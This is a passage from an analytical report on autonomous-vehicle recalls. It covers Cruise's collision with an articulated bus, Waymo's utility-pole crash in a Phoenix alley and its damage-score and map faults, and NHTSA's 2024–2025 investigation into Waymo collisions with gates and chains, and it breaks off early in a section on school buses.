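Cruise reported neither the cause nor the name of the component on the Part 573 form. Its description of the defect still comes fairly close to explaining the cause, because it identifies the wrong conclusion the software reached and which section of the bus that conclusion concerned. It does not explain why the January release contained this behaviour or why Cruise's tests did not catch it.

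Vogt argues that the fault was exceptionally rare. The collision required a particular combination of the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and the moment the bus slowed down, and in simulations even very similar situations hardly ever led to a collision. He also points out that Cruise's cars had driven more than a million miles without a human driver and had no other such collision. Only the miles driven after 12 January could have revealed the fault, so the total is weaker evidence than it appears. The simulations are better evidence, but Cruise published no figures from them.

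### The bus and the pickup

Both cases involved two bodies joined at a pivot, which do not move like one ordinary vehicle. The bus can bend in the middle, and the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck as it travelled. Software will get the shape wrong in a turn if it models such a pair as a single rigid box, and it will fail to account for one body pulling the other if it models them as unrelated. It therefore needs some model of the connection, which can be wrong or, as with the bus, rely on old information.

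Both faults were in prediction rather than detection. Cruise states that its car had detected the bus, and Waymo describes its own fault as a wrong prediction about the towed vehicle. The errors probably differed in direction. Cruise's software misjudged how fast the rear of the bus would move along the lane, while Waymo's may have predicted that the pickup would move sideways out of the lane, although Waymo has not confirmed this. Cruise's error also depended on a section of the bus being hidden, whereas Waymo does not mention anything blocking its cars' view.

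In both cases, a simple forecast from the measured motion of the object directly ahead would probably have been better. The bus collision shows the risk of relying on a more elaborate model after its predictions start to differ from the measurements.

Both companies also began installing new software within days, although Cruise was much faster.

| | Cruise, articulated bus | Waymo, towed pickup |
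|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 2 |
| Systems recalled | 300 | 444 |
| First cars updated | Within 2 days | After 9 days |
| All cars updated | After 2 days | After 32 days |
| Decision to recall | After 6 days | After 58 days |
| Recall report filed | After 11 days | After 64 days |

These figures do not establish that Cruise handled its fault better. A quick repair leaves less time for testing, and a change to prediction can cause new errors elsewhere. Cruise continued its investigation after it deployed the update. Still, each day without a repair exposed passengers and other road users to a known fault, and a car was much more likely to encounter another articulated bus the next day than another pickup towed at an angle.

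The main difference between the cases is that Cruise must have had many recordings of articulated buses, which run through San Francisco all day, while it is at least plausible that Waymo had never recorded anything like the towed pickup. Cruise's software could also represent vehicles that bend. A lack of examples of such buses therefore cannot explain the collision, though Cruise may have had few examples of the particular sequence, in which the bus's front section was visible and then hidden, and the bus braked early.

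Cruise may already have had a requirement against such a collision. Vogt writes that the company does not expect its cars to hit the back of a city bus "under any conditions", and someone at Cruise had very likely thought of this before March 2023. That rule covers every bus and every manoeuvre, but an engineer can't work out from it which combinations to test.

### What another company could have learned

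The Cruise filing became public on 7 April 2023, eight months before the pickup collisions. How useful it was to Waymo or any other developer depended on how broadly they interpreted it.

Read narrowly, Cruise's three conditions are precise enough to define a test. An engineer could simulate an articulated bus that pulls out, hides its own front section and brakes, and then vary the distances, speeds and timing. But a vehicle whose software passed this test could still have hit the towed pickup, because that collision involved a different error.

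NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall (NHTSA, 2023) describes the fault more broadly, as a possible misprediction of "articulated vehicles such as buses and tractor trailers". A developer who reviewed every kind of jointed vehicle in response would probably have considered cars with caravans and tow trucks with their loads. It is less certain that the review would have included a load with its wheels turned, because that would have required asking what happens when the second vehicle does not follow the first. Cruise had the opposite problem, since its software wrongly predicted that the rear of the bus would keep moving.

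Cruise's account also supports slowing down when an object keeps moving differently from its forecast, a general safeguard that might have helped with the pickup. But a car that brakes every time an object departs from its forecast will brake unnecessarily and risk being hit from behind. Claims Journal notes that NHTSA had opened an investigation in December 2022 into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised.

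Cruise's history suggests that lessons from one prediction error do not easily carry over to the next. *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* (McFarland, 2022) reports that a Cruise car turning left in June 2022 stopped in the intersection because it expected an oncoming vehicle to turn in front of it, but the vehicle drove straight on and hit the car. Cruise recalled 80 systems that August, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022). In March 2023, its software mispredicted the movement of a bus, and the car did not slow down when it should have. Because the earlier error had made a car stop when it should have kept going, a repair aimed at the left turn would not necessarily have helped with the bus.

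There appears to be no public evidence that another company changed or tested its software because of the Cruise filing. Waymo mentions neither Cruise nor the bus in its recall report or public statement on the pickup collision. This is only weak evidence that Waymo ignored the case, because a company whose software passed such a test would have had no reason to announce it.

Interviews from the same year give some idea of how likely such learning was. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from different organisations who worked with data on automated driving. None reported using safety-critical data from outside their organisations for design, and one said that even the largest companies "still only have their data". The interviewees saw benefits in sharing data but regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, partly because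 crash data could reveal where a company's software fails. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts, and the study does not discuss recall reports. Those reports might work differently, since the law requires companies to publish their defects even when this could help a competitor.

A recall report is nevertheless a poor substitute for data. One interviewee described how her team looked through the images on which a model had failed, worked out why, added more images of that situation to the training data and tested the model again. Another company could not do this with the bus collision because Cruise published no recordings or sensor data. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest shared virtual platforms that reproduce dangerous road situations without exposing any company's models. The Haight Street collision would suit such a platform well because Cruise has already published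 the conditions that led to it.

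## The utility pole in a Phoenix alley, May 2024

On Tuesday 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole. In the pickup and bus collisions, the software had misjudged where a moving vehicle would go next. The pole was stationary, and according to Waymo's account, the error was instead in the value its software assigned to hitting the pole, and a line was missing from its map.

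### An empty car on its way to a passenger

12News' *Waymo vehicle involved in Phoenix crash*, a local television report, places the crash in an alley near 7th Avenue and Roosevelt Street in downtown Phoenix. Jericka Mitchell, a visitor who had ordered a Waymo to try out the service, heard the crash while she was waiting. "It never made it to pick us up," she told the station.

Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, available as Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7794* (2024), gives the time as 11:47 a.m. and the weather as clear. The car was driving north up the alley with nobody inside when its front hit a pole on the right-hand side. Waymo reported a speed of 8 mph, described the movement as a parking manoeuvre and stated that the car was within its operational design domain (ODD). A tow truck took the car away.

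According to Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, wooden poles stood along both sides of the alley, level with the road and not on a kerb, and yellow stripes on each side showed vehicles where to drive. The car hit the pole as it pulled over. It was pulling over to pick up its passenger, according to ABC17 News' *Waymo recalls driverless cars*.

Accounts of the damage differ. The Phoenix police called it minor and Waymo's recall report mentions "some damage", while ABC17 News describes the car as "severely damaged". IoT World Today's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Recalled After Driving Into Pole* says television pictures showed a badly damaged car. An impact at 8 mph has the same energy as a fall from about 65 centimetres, and a pole concentrates that energy on a narrow part of the car's front, so a large repair bill would not be surprising.

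Mitchell contacted Waymo, which sent a second taxi, presumably with the same software. The second taxi took the same route and got stuck behind the crashed car, according to IoT World Today, and she gave up on the ride.

At 8 mph, a car braking hard (5 metres per second squared) stops in 1.3 metres, in about 0.7 seconds. The pole was permanent, the weather was clear and the Waymo was moving slowly, so the car should have had ample time to stop or steer away. Waymo does not mention any attempt to do either.

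### Four conditions that all had to hold

In the recall report (number 24E-049), Waymo writes that a collision could occur with "a pole or pole-like permanent object" if four conditions were all true:

1. The object was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system gave the object a low damage score.
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
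4. There was no other object near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

The condition about the map explains why an alley was a likely place for this crash. On an ordinary street, utility poles usually stand behind a kerb. If the map marks the kerb as a hard road edge, the car stays on its side of the kerb, whatever value its perception system gives the pole. The alley had no kerb between the poles and the traffic. The yellow stripes evidently did not count as a hard road edge, although a human driver would probably have taken them as a sign to keep to the middle.

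The condition about the damage score implies that the perception system had detected the pole, because it cannot score an object it has not found. Waymo does not give the scale, the value that counts as low, or the kind of damage measured. The score could measure damage to the car, its passengers or the object. If it measures damage to the object, a low score would be almost reasonable, since a utility pole takes little damage from a collision at 8 mph. This one had a minor dent and stayed in service. But such a score would be a poor guide to what a car can safely hit.

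The planning software presumably took the damage score into account when it chose the intended path, so the path was not independent of the score. A high score would have pushed the path away from the pole. The low score allowed a path through the pole, and the car took it because it was pulling over rather than driving straight down the middle of the alley.

The fourth condition implies that the software divided objects into those it would avoid and those it might not. It also suggests how the fault could stay hidden. If a wheelie bin stands beside a pole, a car that keeps clear of the bin also misses the pole, and anyone watching would think it had avoided both. A kerb has the same effect. Most city poles probably have a kerb, parked car, fence or other obstacle close by, so the car could pass thousands of wrongly scored poles without hitting any of them.

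A test that only checked for collisions would have counted all of those passes as successes. To find the fault, an engineer would have had to look at the scores or simulate a pullover towards a pole alone on an open surface.

### Why software might rate objects by the harm of hitting them

Without a rating of this kind, a car would have to treat a plastic bag like a concrete block. *Determining drivability of objects for autonomous vehicles* (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2018), a patent application that Waymo filed in October 2016, describes how automated cars often stop abruptly or swerve for things they could drive over, and how a sudden stop can cause a collision with the car behind.

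Their method has five main steps:

1. Perception supplies a list of objects with their positions, sizes, shapes and speeds.
2. The software removes vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, which the car should never drive over. It can also remove objects that are already in the map, objects away from the car's path, and objects that are jagged or about as tall as the bumper or taller.
3. A learned classifier sorts the rest. An object may be drivable, drivable if it passes between the wheels, not drivable, or not drivable but likely to move away by itself, such as a squirrel. The classifier also states how confident it is.
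4. The software compares the confidence with a threshold. In the patent's example, the car treats an object as drivable only if the classifier is more than 90 per cent confident.
5. If the object is drivable, the car keeps to its path. Otherwise it stops, goes round, or slows down to give the animal time to leave.

In this design, the height check would remove a utility pole before it reached the classifier. If Waymo's software had worked exactly like this in 2024, the crash should not have happened. But a patent describes an invention, not the code in a particular car, and Ferguson and colleagues do not use the term "damage score". Their application shows that Waymo had worked on separating harmful from harmless objects almost eight years before the crash, and that its engineers had thought of a simple safeguard for tall objects. Ferguson and colleagues obtained the patent in February 2019.

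The classifier would learn partly from traffic. The system can label an object drivable if vehicles drive over it, and not drivable if they slow down or steer round it. This works well for cardboard and bricks, which drivers regularly meet in their lane. It would produce few examples of utility poles, because drivers do not run them over and, on most streets, do not have to steer round them. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the company labelled its data this way.

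Ferguson and colleagues also propose a version without a fixed threshold, in which the car's response changes gradually with the confidence, the object's size, the speed limit and how closely another vehicle is following. This version is closer to a planner that weighs the drawbacks of each possible action.

Other developers and researchers have published similar ideas. The 2020 patent *Post collision analysis-based vehicle action optimization for autonomous driving vehicles* assigns each nearby object a "collision cost", which represents the potential damage from hitting it. Once a collision has become inevitable, the software steers towards the object with the lowest cost. The collision in the alley, however, appears to have been avoidable. Wang and Gerdts (2024), in *Path planning for autonomous vehicles with minimal collision severity*, propose a planner that evaluates the severity of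 collisions with stationary and moving obstacles.

### How a low score can make the pole the cheaper path

The following example shows how such a rating could lead a car into a pole. All the numbers are invented, and Waymo's planner may work quite differently.

Suppose the planner gives each path two penalties, one for inconvenience (delay, discomfort, a longer walk for the passenger) and one for expected damage, which is the probability of hitting an object multiplied by that object's damage score. The planner takes the path with the lowest total.

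The car is about to pull over on the right, where a pole stands. Pulling over directly causes no inconvenience but is certain to hit the pole, so the penalty for that path is the pole's damage score. Driving past the pole and stopping ten metres further on hits nothing but has an inconvenience penalty of 4. The car takes the path with the lower penalty, so it drives on if the pole's damage score is 100 but turns into the pole if the score is 2.

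The same numbers show why each of Waymo's four conditions had to hold.

| Situation | Cost of the path through the pole | Cost of the best path that misses it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 2 | 4 | Hits the pole |
| The map has a hard road edge in front of the pole | Forbidden | 4 | Misses |
| The pole has a score of 100 | 100 | 4 | Misses |
| The car is driving straight on and has no reason to pull over | 2 | 0 | Misses |
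| A bin with a score of 30 stands beside the pole, also in the path | 32 | 4 | Misses |

Repeating the calculation would not have helped, because the score stays at 2 in every cycle. As the car gets closer, missing the pole requires harder braking or sharper steering, which may raise the penalty for the safe path from 4 to, say, 6 and widen the gap in favor of the collision.

The example also shows that a small correction to the score might not be enough. In general, the planner chooses a path that risks contact whenever *pD* < *c*, where *p* is the probability of contact, *D* the damage score and *c* the inconvenience of a path that misses the object. With *c* = 4, raising the score from 2 to 5 prevents the collision if *p* = 1. But if *p* = 0.5, the expected damage is 2.5 and the car still takes the risky path. For the car to avoid the pole when *p* = 0.1, the score would have to be above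 40.

Waymo's description would also fit a simpler design, in which the software ignores every object with a score below some limit, as it might for leaves or steam, and plans as if the pole were not there. Such a planner would hit the pole at 25 mph as readily as at 8. A planner that weighs penalties might also scale the collision penalty with speed. The energy of an impact at 25 mph is almost ten times that at 8 mph, so a penalty of 2 would rise to nearly 20 and the car would take the safe path. The fault would then appear only in slow manoeuvres such as a pullover. Waymo's wording gives little support to speed scaling, though, because it says that perception assigned the score to the object and doesn't mention the car's speed.

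### Koopman's reading

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, analysed the crash in a blog post, *Waymo vs. utility pole smackdown*. He argues that the car detected the pole and correctly classified it as a utility pole, but that a setting somewhere in the software treated hitting utility poles as acceptable. He sees no mapping error, because the whole surface of the alley was drivable apart from an occasional pole. He therefore calls the change to the map "a workaround only".

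Koopman describes this as his best attempt at explaining the collision. He uses the word "speculate" only for a more specific idea, that each type of object has an attribute for whether it is all right to hit. In his account, people probably set these attributes at least partly by hand, and someone set the one for utility poles incorrectly. He concedes that there are other possibilities and prefers this one as the simplest. But several claims he states as facts also go beyond the recall report.

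| Koopman's claim | His degree of certainty | Support in Waymo's recall report |
|---|---|---|
| The car detected the pole | Stated as fact | Strong, since perception gave it a score |
| The car classified it correctly as a utility pole | Stated as fact | None either way |
| The software treated hitting the pole as acceptable | Stated as fact | Fairly strong ("low damage score") |
| The same setting applied to all utility poles everywhere | Stated as fact | None, and the wording leans slightly against it |
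| People set the value for each type of object by hand | Speculation | None |
| The map contained no error | Stated as fact | The wording leans against it |

The claim about classification matters because a low score could have another cause. Perception may have misclassified the pole as something fairly harmless to hit, such as a flexible plastic post that separates lanes, and the low score would have been correct for that object. Waymo says only that perception assigned the score and does not say how it classified the pole.

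Waymo listed the low score as a separate condition of the defect, which suggests that some utility poles had low scores and others did not. If every pole had a low score, Waymo could have described the defect as affecting poles. Variation between poles would fit a learned component that judges each object by its appearance better than a fixed value for the whole type. This is weak evidence, since whoever drafted the report may just have wanted to name every part of the fault.

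One wrong value for all utility poles would be easy to correct, and the correction would be easy to check. But if a learned component underrated only some poles, engineers would have to find out which ones and why, and could be less sure that they had found them all.

Koopman also asks how a low score for utility poles could have got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Road testing may have missed the error largely because kerbs, bins and parked cars kept Waymo's cars away from poles, and Koopman suspects that the car could drive down the middle of the alley without trouble. But if there was a table with an entry for utility poles, a reviewer could have found the wrong value just by reading it. Missing it there would be more embarrassing for Waymo, and anyone who doubts that its review was so poor has reason to doubt that there was such a table.

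### The map and "Waymo specifications"

The recall report conflicts with Koopman most clearly on the map. Waymo says its second measure is to update the map "to ensure that the map meets Waymo specifications" near poles and similar permanent objects, by including a hard road edge between the object and the driveable surface. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo recalls 600+ self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* quotes the company's full statement, which refers to "a mapping and software issue".

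Waymo does not say in the recall report when it wrote the specification that calls for a hard road edge in front of such poles. The natural reading is that the specification already existed and the map of this alley did not meet it, which would be a mapping error, at least by the company's own standard. But Waymo may have added the rule about poles after the crash and then changed the map to match, in which case the requirement was missing when the crash happened.

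Koopman's point holds either way, if it is put more narrowly. A map can describe a surface accurately and still fall short of a specification. The old map was not wrong about the alley, because a car could physically drive on the strip of ground between two poles. The hard road edge is an instruction to the car to keep away, and it compensates for the car's failure to make a judgement it should have been able to make with its own sensors.

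The map also protects the car only from objects that somebody has added to it. If a utility company installs a new pole after the survey, or a builder puts up a temporary one, the car again depends on the damage score. This is the best reason to regard the map change as a workaround. It is still useful as a second barrier, because the car would hit a pole only if perception misjudged it and the map also lacked a hard road edge there.

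Waymo listed the software and the map as separate defective components but treated them as one problem. Its Safety Board based the recall on the "combination of software and map" in use before the updates. NHTSA emphasized the software more in its letter acknowledging the recall. The subject line refers to a software error, and the agency wrote in its summary that the systems "could fail to avoid a pole or similar object". It left out all four conditions, just as it had left out most of the detail in Waymo's description of the towed pickup.

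### The remedy

Waymo began producing map updates on the day of the crash. The next day its Field Safety Committee took over the analysis and the development of both measures. The remaining steps followed within three weeks.

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 May | The crash, and the start of work on the map |
| 22 May | The Field Safety Committee begins to oversee the analysis |
| 29 May to 3 June | All affected cars receive the new software |
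| 4 June | Waymo completes the map update |
| 5 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| By 6 June | All affected cars are using the new map |
| 10 June | Waymo files the recall report |
| 12 June | NHTSA acknowledges it |

Waymo took 16 days to finish the remedy, compared with 32 for the towed pickup, and 15 days to decide on a recall, compared with 58. It had some practice from the earlier recall. It also had reason to hurry, because NHTSA had just opened an investigation that covered Waymo's collisions with stationary objects.

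Wessling reports that engineers installed the software at the central depot, where the cars regularly return for maintenance, rather than over the air. That would explain why the installation took six days.

ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* describes the 672 recalled systems as the entire fleet. Waymo's definition is slightly narrower, covering only cars that can drive without a human. The production dates run from 17 March 2022 to 4 June 2024, so if the fault was there from the beginning, it was on the road for more than 26 months. Unlike in the pickup case, Waymo did not claim in the recall report that the situation was exceptionally rare or that its analysis had confirmed a low severity. Either claim would have been harder to defend, since poles are common and none of the four conditions limits the speed of the impact.

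It is unclear what the new software does. Waymo describes it as a "fully-validated" update that improves the response to poles and similar permanent objects, but gives no test results. DeMattia (2024), in *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher ‘Damage Score’*, reports that Waymo raised the score for telephone poles. That is a plausible guess, but Waymo could also have left the scores alone and changed the planning software to avoid every tall, fixed object. That change would resemble the height check in the 2016 patent application and would protect the car even if the perception software made an error about the next pole.

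The scale of the map work is also unknown. Waymo's wording suggests that it looked beyond the one alley for other poles without a hard road edge. Its Phoenix service area alone covered 315 square miles after an expansion in early June, so two weeks would have been very little time for people to inspect every street by eye. The company may have searched its map data automatically or started with the alleys.

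Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers until the updates arrived. The towed pickup had left the road by the end of the day, but the poles stayed in place, so any car that pulled over in that alley could meet the same conditions again. Waymo does not mention a temporary ban on stopping in alleys, which would have meant a short walk for passengers.

Waymo reported another collision with a pole in June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). A car was reversing into a space in a Phoenix car park at 1 mph when its rear touched the pole. The report does not connect this collision with the 2024 defect, and a misjudged distance is at least as likely to explain it as a low damage score.

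DeMattia wrote that he would love to see which other objects had low damage scores. Waymo has not published a list, and its recall report does not mention any review of the scores for objects other than poles and pole-like ones.

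## Gates and chains, and the federal investigation of 2024 to 2025

NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo, PE24-016, on 13 May 2024, eight days before the driverless car hit the pole in the Phoenix alley. The investigation began with 22 reports and lasted 14 months. During that time Waymo filed another recall, after sixteen collisions in two years with gates, chains and similar barriers.

### Twenty-two reports

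The opening notice, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), lists the subject as "Unexpected ADS behavior". Seventeen of the 22 reports concerned crashes that Waymo itself had reported to the agency. The other five came from public sources and included reports of cars driving towards oncoming traffic or entering construction zones. NHTSA knew of no injuries.

In each crash, the Waymo was the only vehicle being driven, so no other driver could have caused it. NHTSA planned to examine how well the automated driving system responded to traffic control devices and avoided parked vehicles and "stationary and semi-stationary objects such as gates and chains". In some cases, a test driver was on board and the system disengaged just before the incident.

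Eight of the crashes happened in Arizona. 12News' *Waymo is being investigated in Arizona for 8 driverless crashes* reports that four were in car parks, that four of the cars had passengers, and that the cars were travelling at 2 to 35 mph before the crashes. Phillips Law's *Viral Waymo Swerving Vehicle Video Demonstrates Potential Dangers of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a blog post by a firm that looks for injured clients, repeats an Arizona Republic list in which two cars hit gates and one hit a chain. The others hit a fixed object during a right turn, spikes at a car park entrance, or a rock and some debris, or were damaged in a construction zone.

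Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Fortune (2024) that investigations and recalls were the only enforcement powers NHTSA then had over automated vehicles. He welcomed the agency's attempt to find out why the cars behaved as they did.

### What NHTSA wanted to know

On 23 May NHTSA sent Waymo its first information request and added nine incidents, including the pole crash. Without specifying which, it wrote that several of the incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

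For each incident, NHTSA asked for a brief explanation of the decisions that led to it and for video starting 30 seconds beforehand. It also asked for the video to be shown alongside the car's planned path and the movements the car had predicted for other road users. This material could show whether an error lay in perception, prediction or planning. Waymo could ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, but it risked a fine of up to $27,168 a day for each violation if it did not answer fully.

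The second request, dated 11 June, was much broader. NHTSA asked for mileage by month and place, every relevant change to the system since March 2020, and any further changes planned for the next 120 days. It also asked how Waymo chose which roads and private properties to map, how its cars recognised gated property, and what happened when someone moved a traffic control device after Waymo had surveyed the area. The request counted a gate or chain that controls traffic on private property as a traffic control device, so a car had to identify a barrier's purpose as well as avoid hitting it.

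In one question, NHTSA asked about objects "that are normally stationary, but are detected as moving", and gave an object on a trailer as an example. Neither the request nor any of the press coverage identifies the incident behind the question. The best candidate is the one in a video listed in the agency's first request, which shows a Waymo in Phoenix repeatedly leaving its lane behind a towed tree.

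In a caption quoted by Phillips Law, the man who posted the video said he had seen the car "heading to the curb several times" on 15th Avenue behind a landscaping truck "with a tree in the back", but wasn't sure that the tree was the reason. The tree is a more likely source for the question than the December pickup, because trees, unlike pickups, are normally stationary.

Nobody has published an explanation of the swerving, but a simple error could produce it. Suppose the Waymo is following 15 metres behind the tree at 10 metres per second, and its software treats trees as stationary. The software calculates that the car will reach the tree in 1.5 seconds and starts to steer round it. A second later the tree is still 15 metres ahead. If the software then reclassifies the tree as moving, the car returns to its lane, and if the software later switches back, the car swerves again. Branches shifting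 in the wind could have had a similar effect by changing the tree's outline.

ABC15's *What happens when a Waymo gets confused?*, a local television investigation, describes the same video. In the report, Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the pole crash, says that a system that learns from examples often shows "false confidence" when it encounters something it has no example of. He was speaking generally, but if his explanation applies here, the missing example was probably a tree travelling down the road, since Waymo's recordings must contain a great many stationary trees.

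### Sixteen collisions with barriers

Waymo's recall report on the barrier collisions, number 25E-034, is dated 12 May 2025 and covers 1,212 systems. Waymo writes that NHTSA, in its first request, cited seven collisions with chains or gates that occurred between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024. Waymo later told the agency about nine more that occurred between 28 February and 11 December 2024. None of the sixteen collisions caused an injury.

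Waymo attributes each collision either to how its system detected the object or to how the system then "responded to the detection", which covers errors in perception and in everything that follows it. Read literally, this wording implies that the cars detected the barrier in some way every time. Waymo does not say how many collisions were of each kind, and it again entered "NR" for the cause. It also lists no conditions for these collisions, although it listed four for the pole.

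Platform Aeronaut reproduces the individual crash reports, which are more informative. Waymo does not identify the sixteen collisions by report number, but these five match them in type and period.

| Date | Place | What happened | Waymo's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Los Angeles | An automatic gate had started to close, and the car's right side touched it | 8 mph |
| April 2024 | Paradise Valley | The car drove through a barrier after an SUV had come out, and the arm came down | 5 mph |
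| May 2024 | Tempe | The car turned into a university car park and hit a chain across the entrance | 3 mph |
| August 2024 | Scottsdale | The gate of a housing estate began to close and hit the doors on the passenger side | 10 mph |
| December 2024 | Los Angeles | The car had stopped at a barrier, and set off after the arm had risen for another vehicle | 4 mph |

Because a chain is thin, a car may detect it late. If a chain 2 centimetres thick hangs level across the entrance and the car's lidar beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, the beams are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres and could all miss it. At 5 metres they are less than 2 centimetres apart, so at least one must hit it. A car travelling at 3 mph takes almost four seconds to cover 5 metres and can stop in about 20 centimetres. The left turn in Tempe may have shortened the warning, but even one second would have been enough. If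 these invented figures are roughly right, the car probably received some signal from the chain, and its software then discarded the signal or failed to act on it.

The gates and barrier arms in the other four reports are much larger than a chain, but they moved. In Paradise Valley the car waited outside the barrier, let the SUV out and then drove in. A human driver would probably have suspected that the arm had gone up for the SUV and would come down again behind it. The car needed about two seconds to pass under the arm at 5 mph, so a forecast of the next few seconds would have been long enough. Prediction, however, usually deals with road users, and a gate arm isn't one. Software that treated the arm as a fixed object might have forecast no movement at all and regarded the open entrance as free space. (Waymo has not said whether its software worked this way.)

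The towed tree may have been a problem for the same reason, because it was also a moving object that is normally fixed. This explanation doesn't fit the chain in Tempe well, because the chain was just hanging there. One recall therefore seems to cover at least two different errors, and more recordings of chains would have done little to help a car whose software did not predict that a gate arm would fall.

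None of these barriers stood in a place that Waymo had excluded. Waymo stated in the Tempe and Paradise Valley reports that the car was within its operational design domain (ODD). In Paradise Valley, the pickup point was on the far side of the barrier, so the trip required the car to pass through it.

The total of sixteen may be too low. Waymo did not file the Paradise Valley report until November 2024, seven months after the collision, and Platform Aeronaut quotes the company as saying it "later received notice that the gate sustained damage". The crash might never have been counted if the gate's owner had not complained.

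### Days for the pole, months for the gates

The pole and the barriers were all in the path of a slow-moving car, but Waymo handled the two problems very differently.

| | Utility pole | Gates and chains |
|---|---|---|
| Known collisions | 1 | 16 |
| From the first collision to the first cars with new software | 8 days | 23 months |
| Time to install the software in all cars | 6 days | 49 days |
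| Decision to recall | 2 days after the software was in all cars | 126 days after |
| Systems recalled | 672 | 1,212 |

The 23-month figure is somewhat unfair to Waymo, since nobody could have seen a pattern after one collision. Still, the new software appeared almost six months after NHTSA began its investigation.

Part of the difference is technical. A pole doesn't move, so Waymo could protect it by adding a line to the map as well as changing the software. A map can record that a car park has a gate, but not whether the gate is open or about to close, and a chain may hang across an entrance only at night. The car's software has to detect these conditions on the spot, and changes to how it does so need careful testing, because software that is too cautious around gates will leave cars stranded outside open ones.

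Waymo also seems to have regarded the collisions with barriers less as a defect than as "an area for improvement". It writes that its internal safety processes had "previously identified" them as such, and that software updates were already in progress when NHTSA began its investigation. This is plausible, since the collisions went back 17 months and Waymo had itself reported several of them to the agency. But Waymo does not say when it noticed the problem or describe the updates. NHTSA could check the claim because it had asked for all past and planned changes, but the public could not.

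If the claim is true, Waymo was looking for faults in its own fleet, but it also kept its cars on the road with a known fault for at least six months, with no mention of any temporary measure such as avoiding gated car parks. That may have been reasonable for collisions at walking pace, which usually damaged the gate more than the car. But the low speeds are at best a partial defence. NHTSA had noted that pedestrians and other road users were nearby in several of the incidents it was investigating, and a car that misjudges a closing gate may push the gate or its broken arm into someone.

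During these months Waymo and NHTSA discussed how to evaluate "comparative risk for autonomous vehicles". Waymo does not say what either side argued. It may have argued that a fleet with fewer serious crashes than human drivers does not pose an unreasonable risk just because its cars sometimes hit gates. According to company figures cited by ABC15, Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment over their first 25 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. But recalls concern particular faults, so a carmaker with an excellent overall safety record still has to recall a faulty seat belt.

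A rare fault also causes collisions more often as a fleet drives more. Waymo's fleet had driven roughly 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, and sixteen collisions over that distance is about one every three million miles. According to ABC15, Waymo was driving a million miles a week by the end of October, so at the same collision rate it could expect another such collision about every three weeks.

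Waymo released the new software on 7 November 2024, and every car had it by 26 December, so the last collision Waymo lists, on 11 December, happened during the rollout. The Los Angeles collision with the barrier arm may be the same one, but the published report omits the day. It is also unclear whether the car had received the update. If it had, the new software failed with a type of barrier it was supposed to handle; if not, a rollout shorter than seven weeks might have prevented the collision. Waymo claims only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, and gives no figures.

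Waymo's Safety Board decided on the barrier recall on 1 May 2025. The recall form is dated seven working days later, although the rule allows five. Waymo may still have met the deadline, because the form could be a later version of the original filing. The form for the towed pickup recall was also dated later than the original filing date NHTSA gave.

### How the investigation ended

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 July 2025 without further action. The agency cited its analysis of the available data and Waymo's recalls over the pole and the barriers, according to *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025). A Waymo spokesperson said the company was pleased.

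The number of incidents had by then grown from 22 to 367, of which 109 were crashes and one had caused an injury. Asianet Newsable (2025) and *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* both give these figures. The increase does not mean that Waymo's cars had become worse, because NHTSA's second request had widened the investigation to every allegation of similar behaviour that Waymo knew of, and had asked for complaints and claims going back to July 2021. Crashes fell from more than three quarters of the reports to 30 per cent, as one would expect if most of the added reports were complaints about how a car had driven.

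The two recalls account for at most 17 of the 109 crashes, namely the pole crash and sixteen barrier collisions. Some of the others presumably involved parked vehicles, which NHTSA had named in the opening notice. If Waymo is right that nobody was hurt at the barriers or the pole, the one injury must have happened in another kind of crash. Neither recall dealt with cars that entered construction zones or drove in the opposing lane. NHTSA may have concluded that these incidents were too minor or too varied to amount to a defect, or that later software had dealt with them, but no such explanation appears in the press reports on the closing, nor does any mention of the towed tree.

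Collisions with gates continued after the update, though few cases have been published. Platform Aeronaut reports that one car hit a gate arm in Atlanta in April 2025, four months after the whole fleet had received the new software. In November 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a closed gate and then crept forward at 1 mph. According to Waymo's account, reported by Platform Aeronaut, the gate swung open into the road towards the car. The car had recognised the gate and yielded to it, but had not left room for it to open.

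## School buses, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, 2025 to 2026

After the recall over gates and chains, Waymo recalled its driving system five more times between December 2025 and November 2026. The problems included cars that started moving again beside stopped school buses, a car that drove into floodwater, and cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The public record on these three is detailed enough to judge how well a fix written after an incident lasts.

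### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a school bus. The bus was stopped with its red lights flashing, its stop arm out and a second arm extended at the front. According to NHTSA, the Waymo stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove along the other side past the stop arm. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. It knew of only this one incident, from a media report, but thought similar ones had very likely happened before, given that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

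KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 cases since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was allegedly still in the road.

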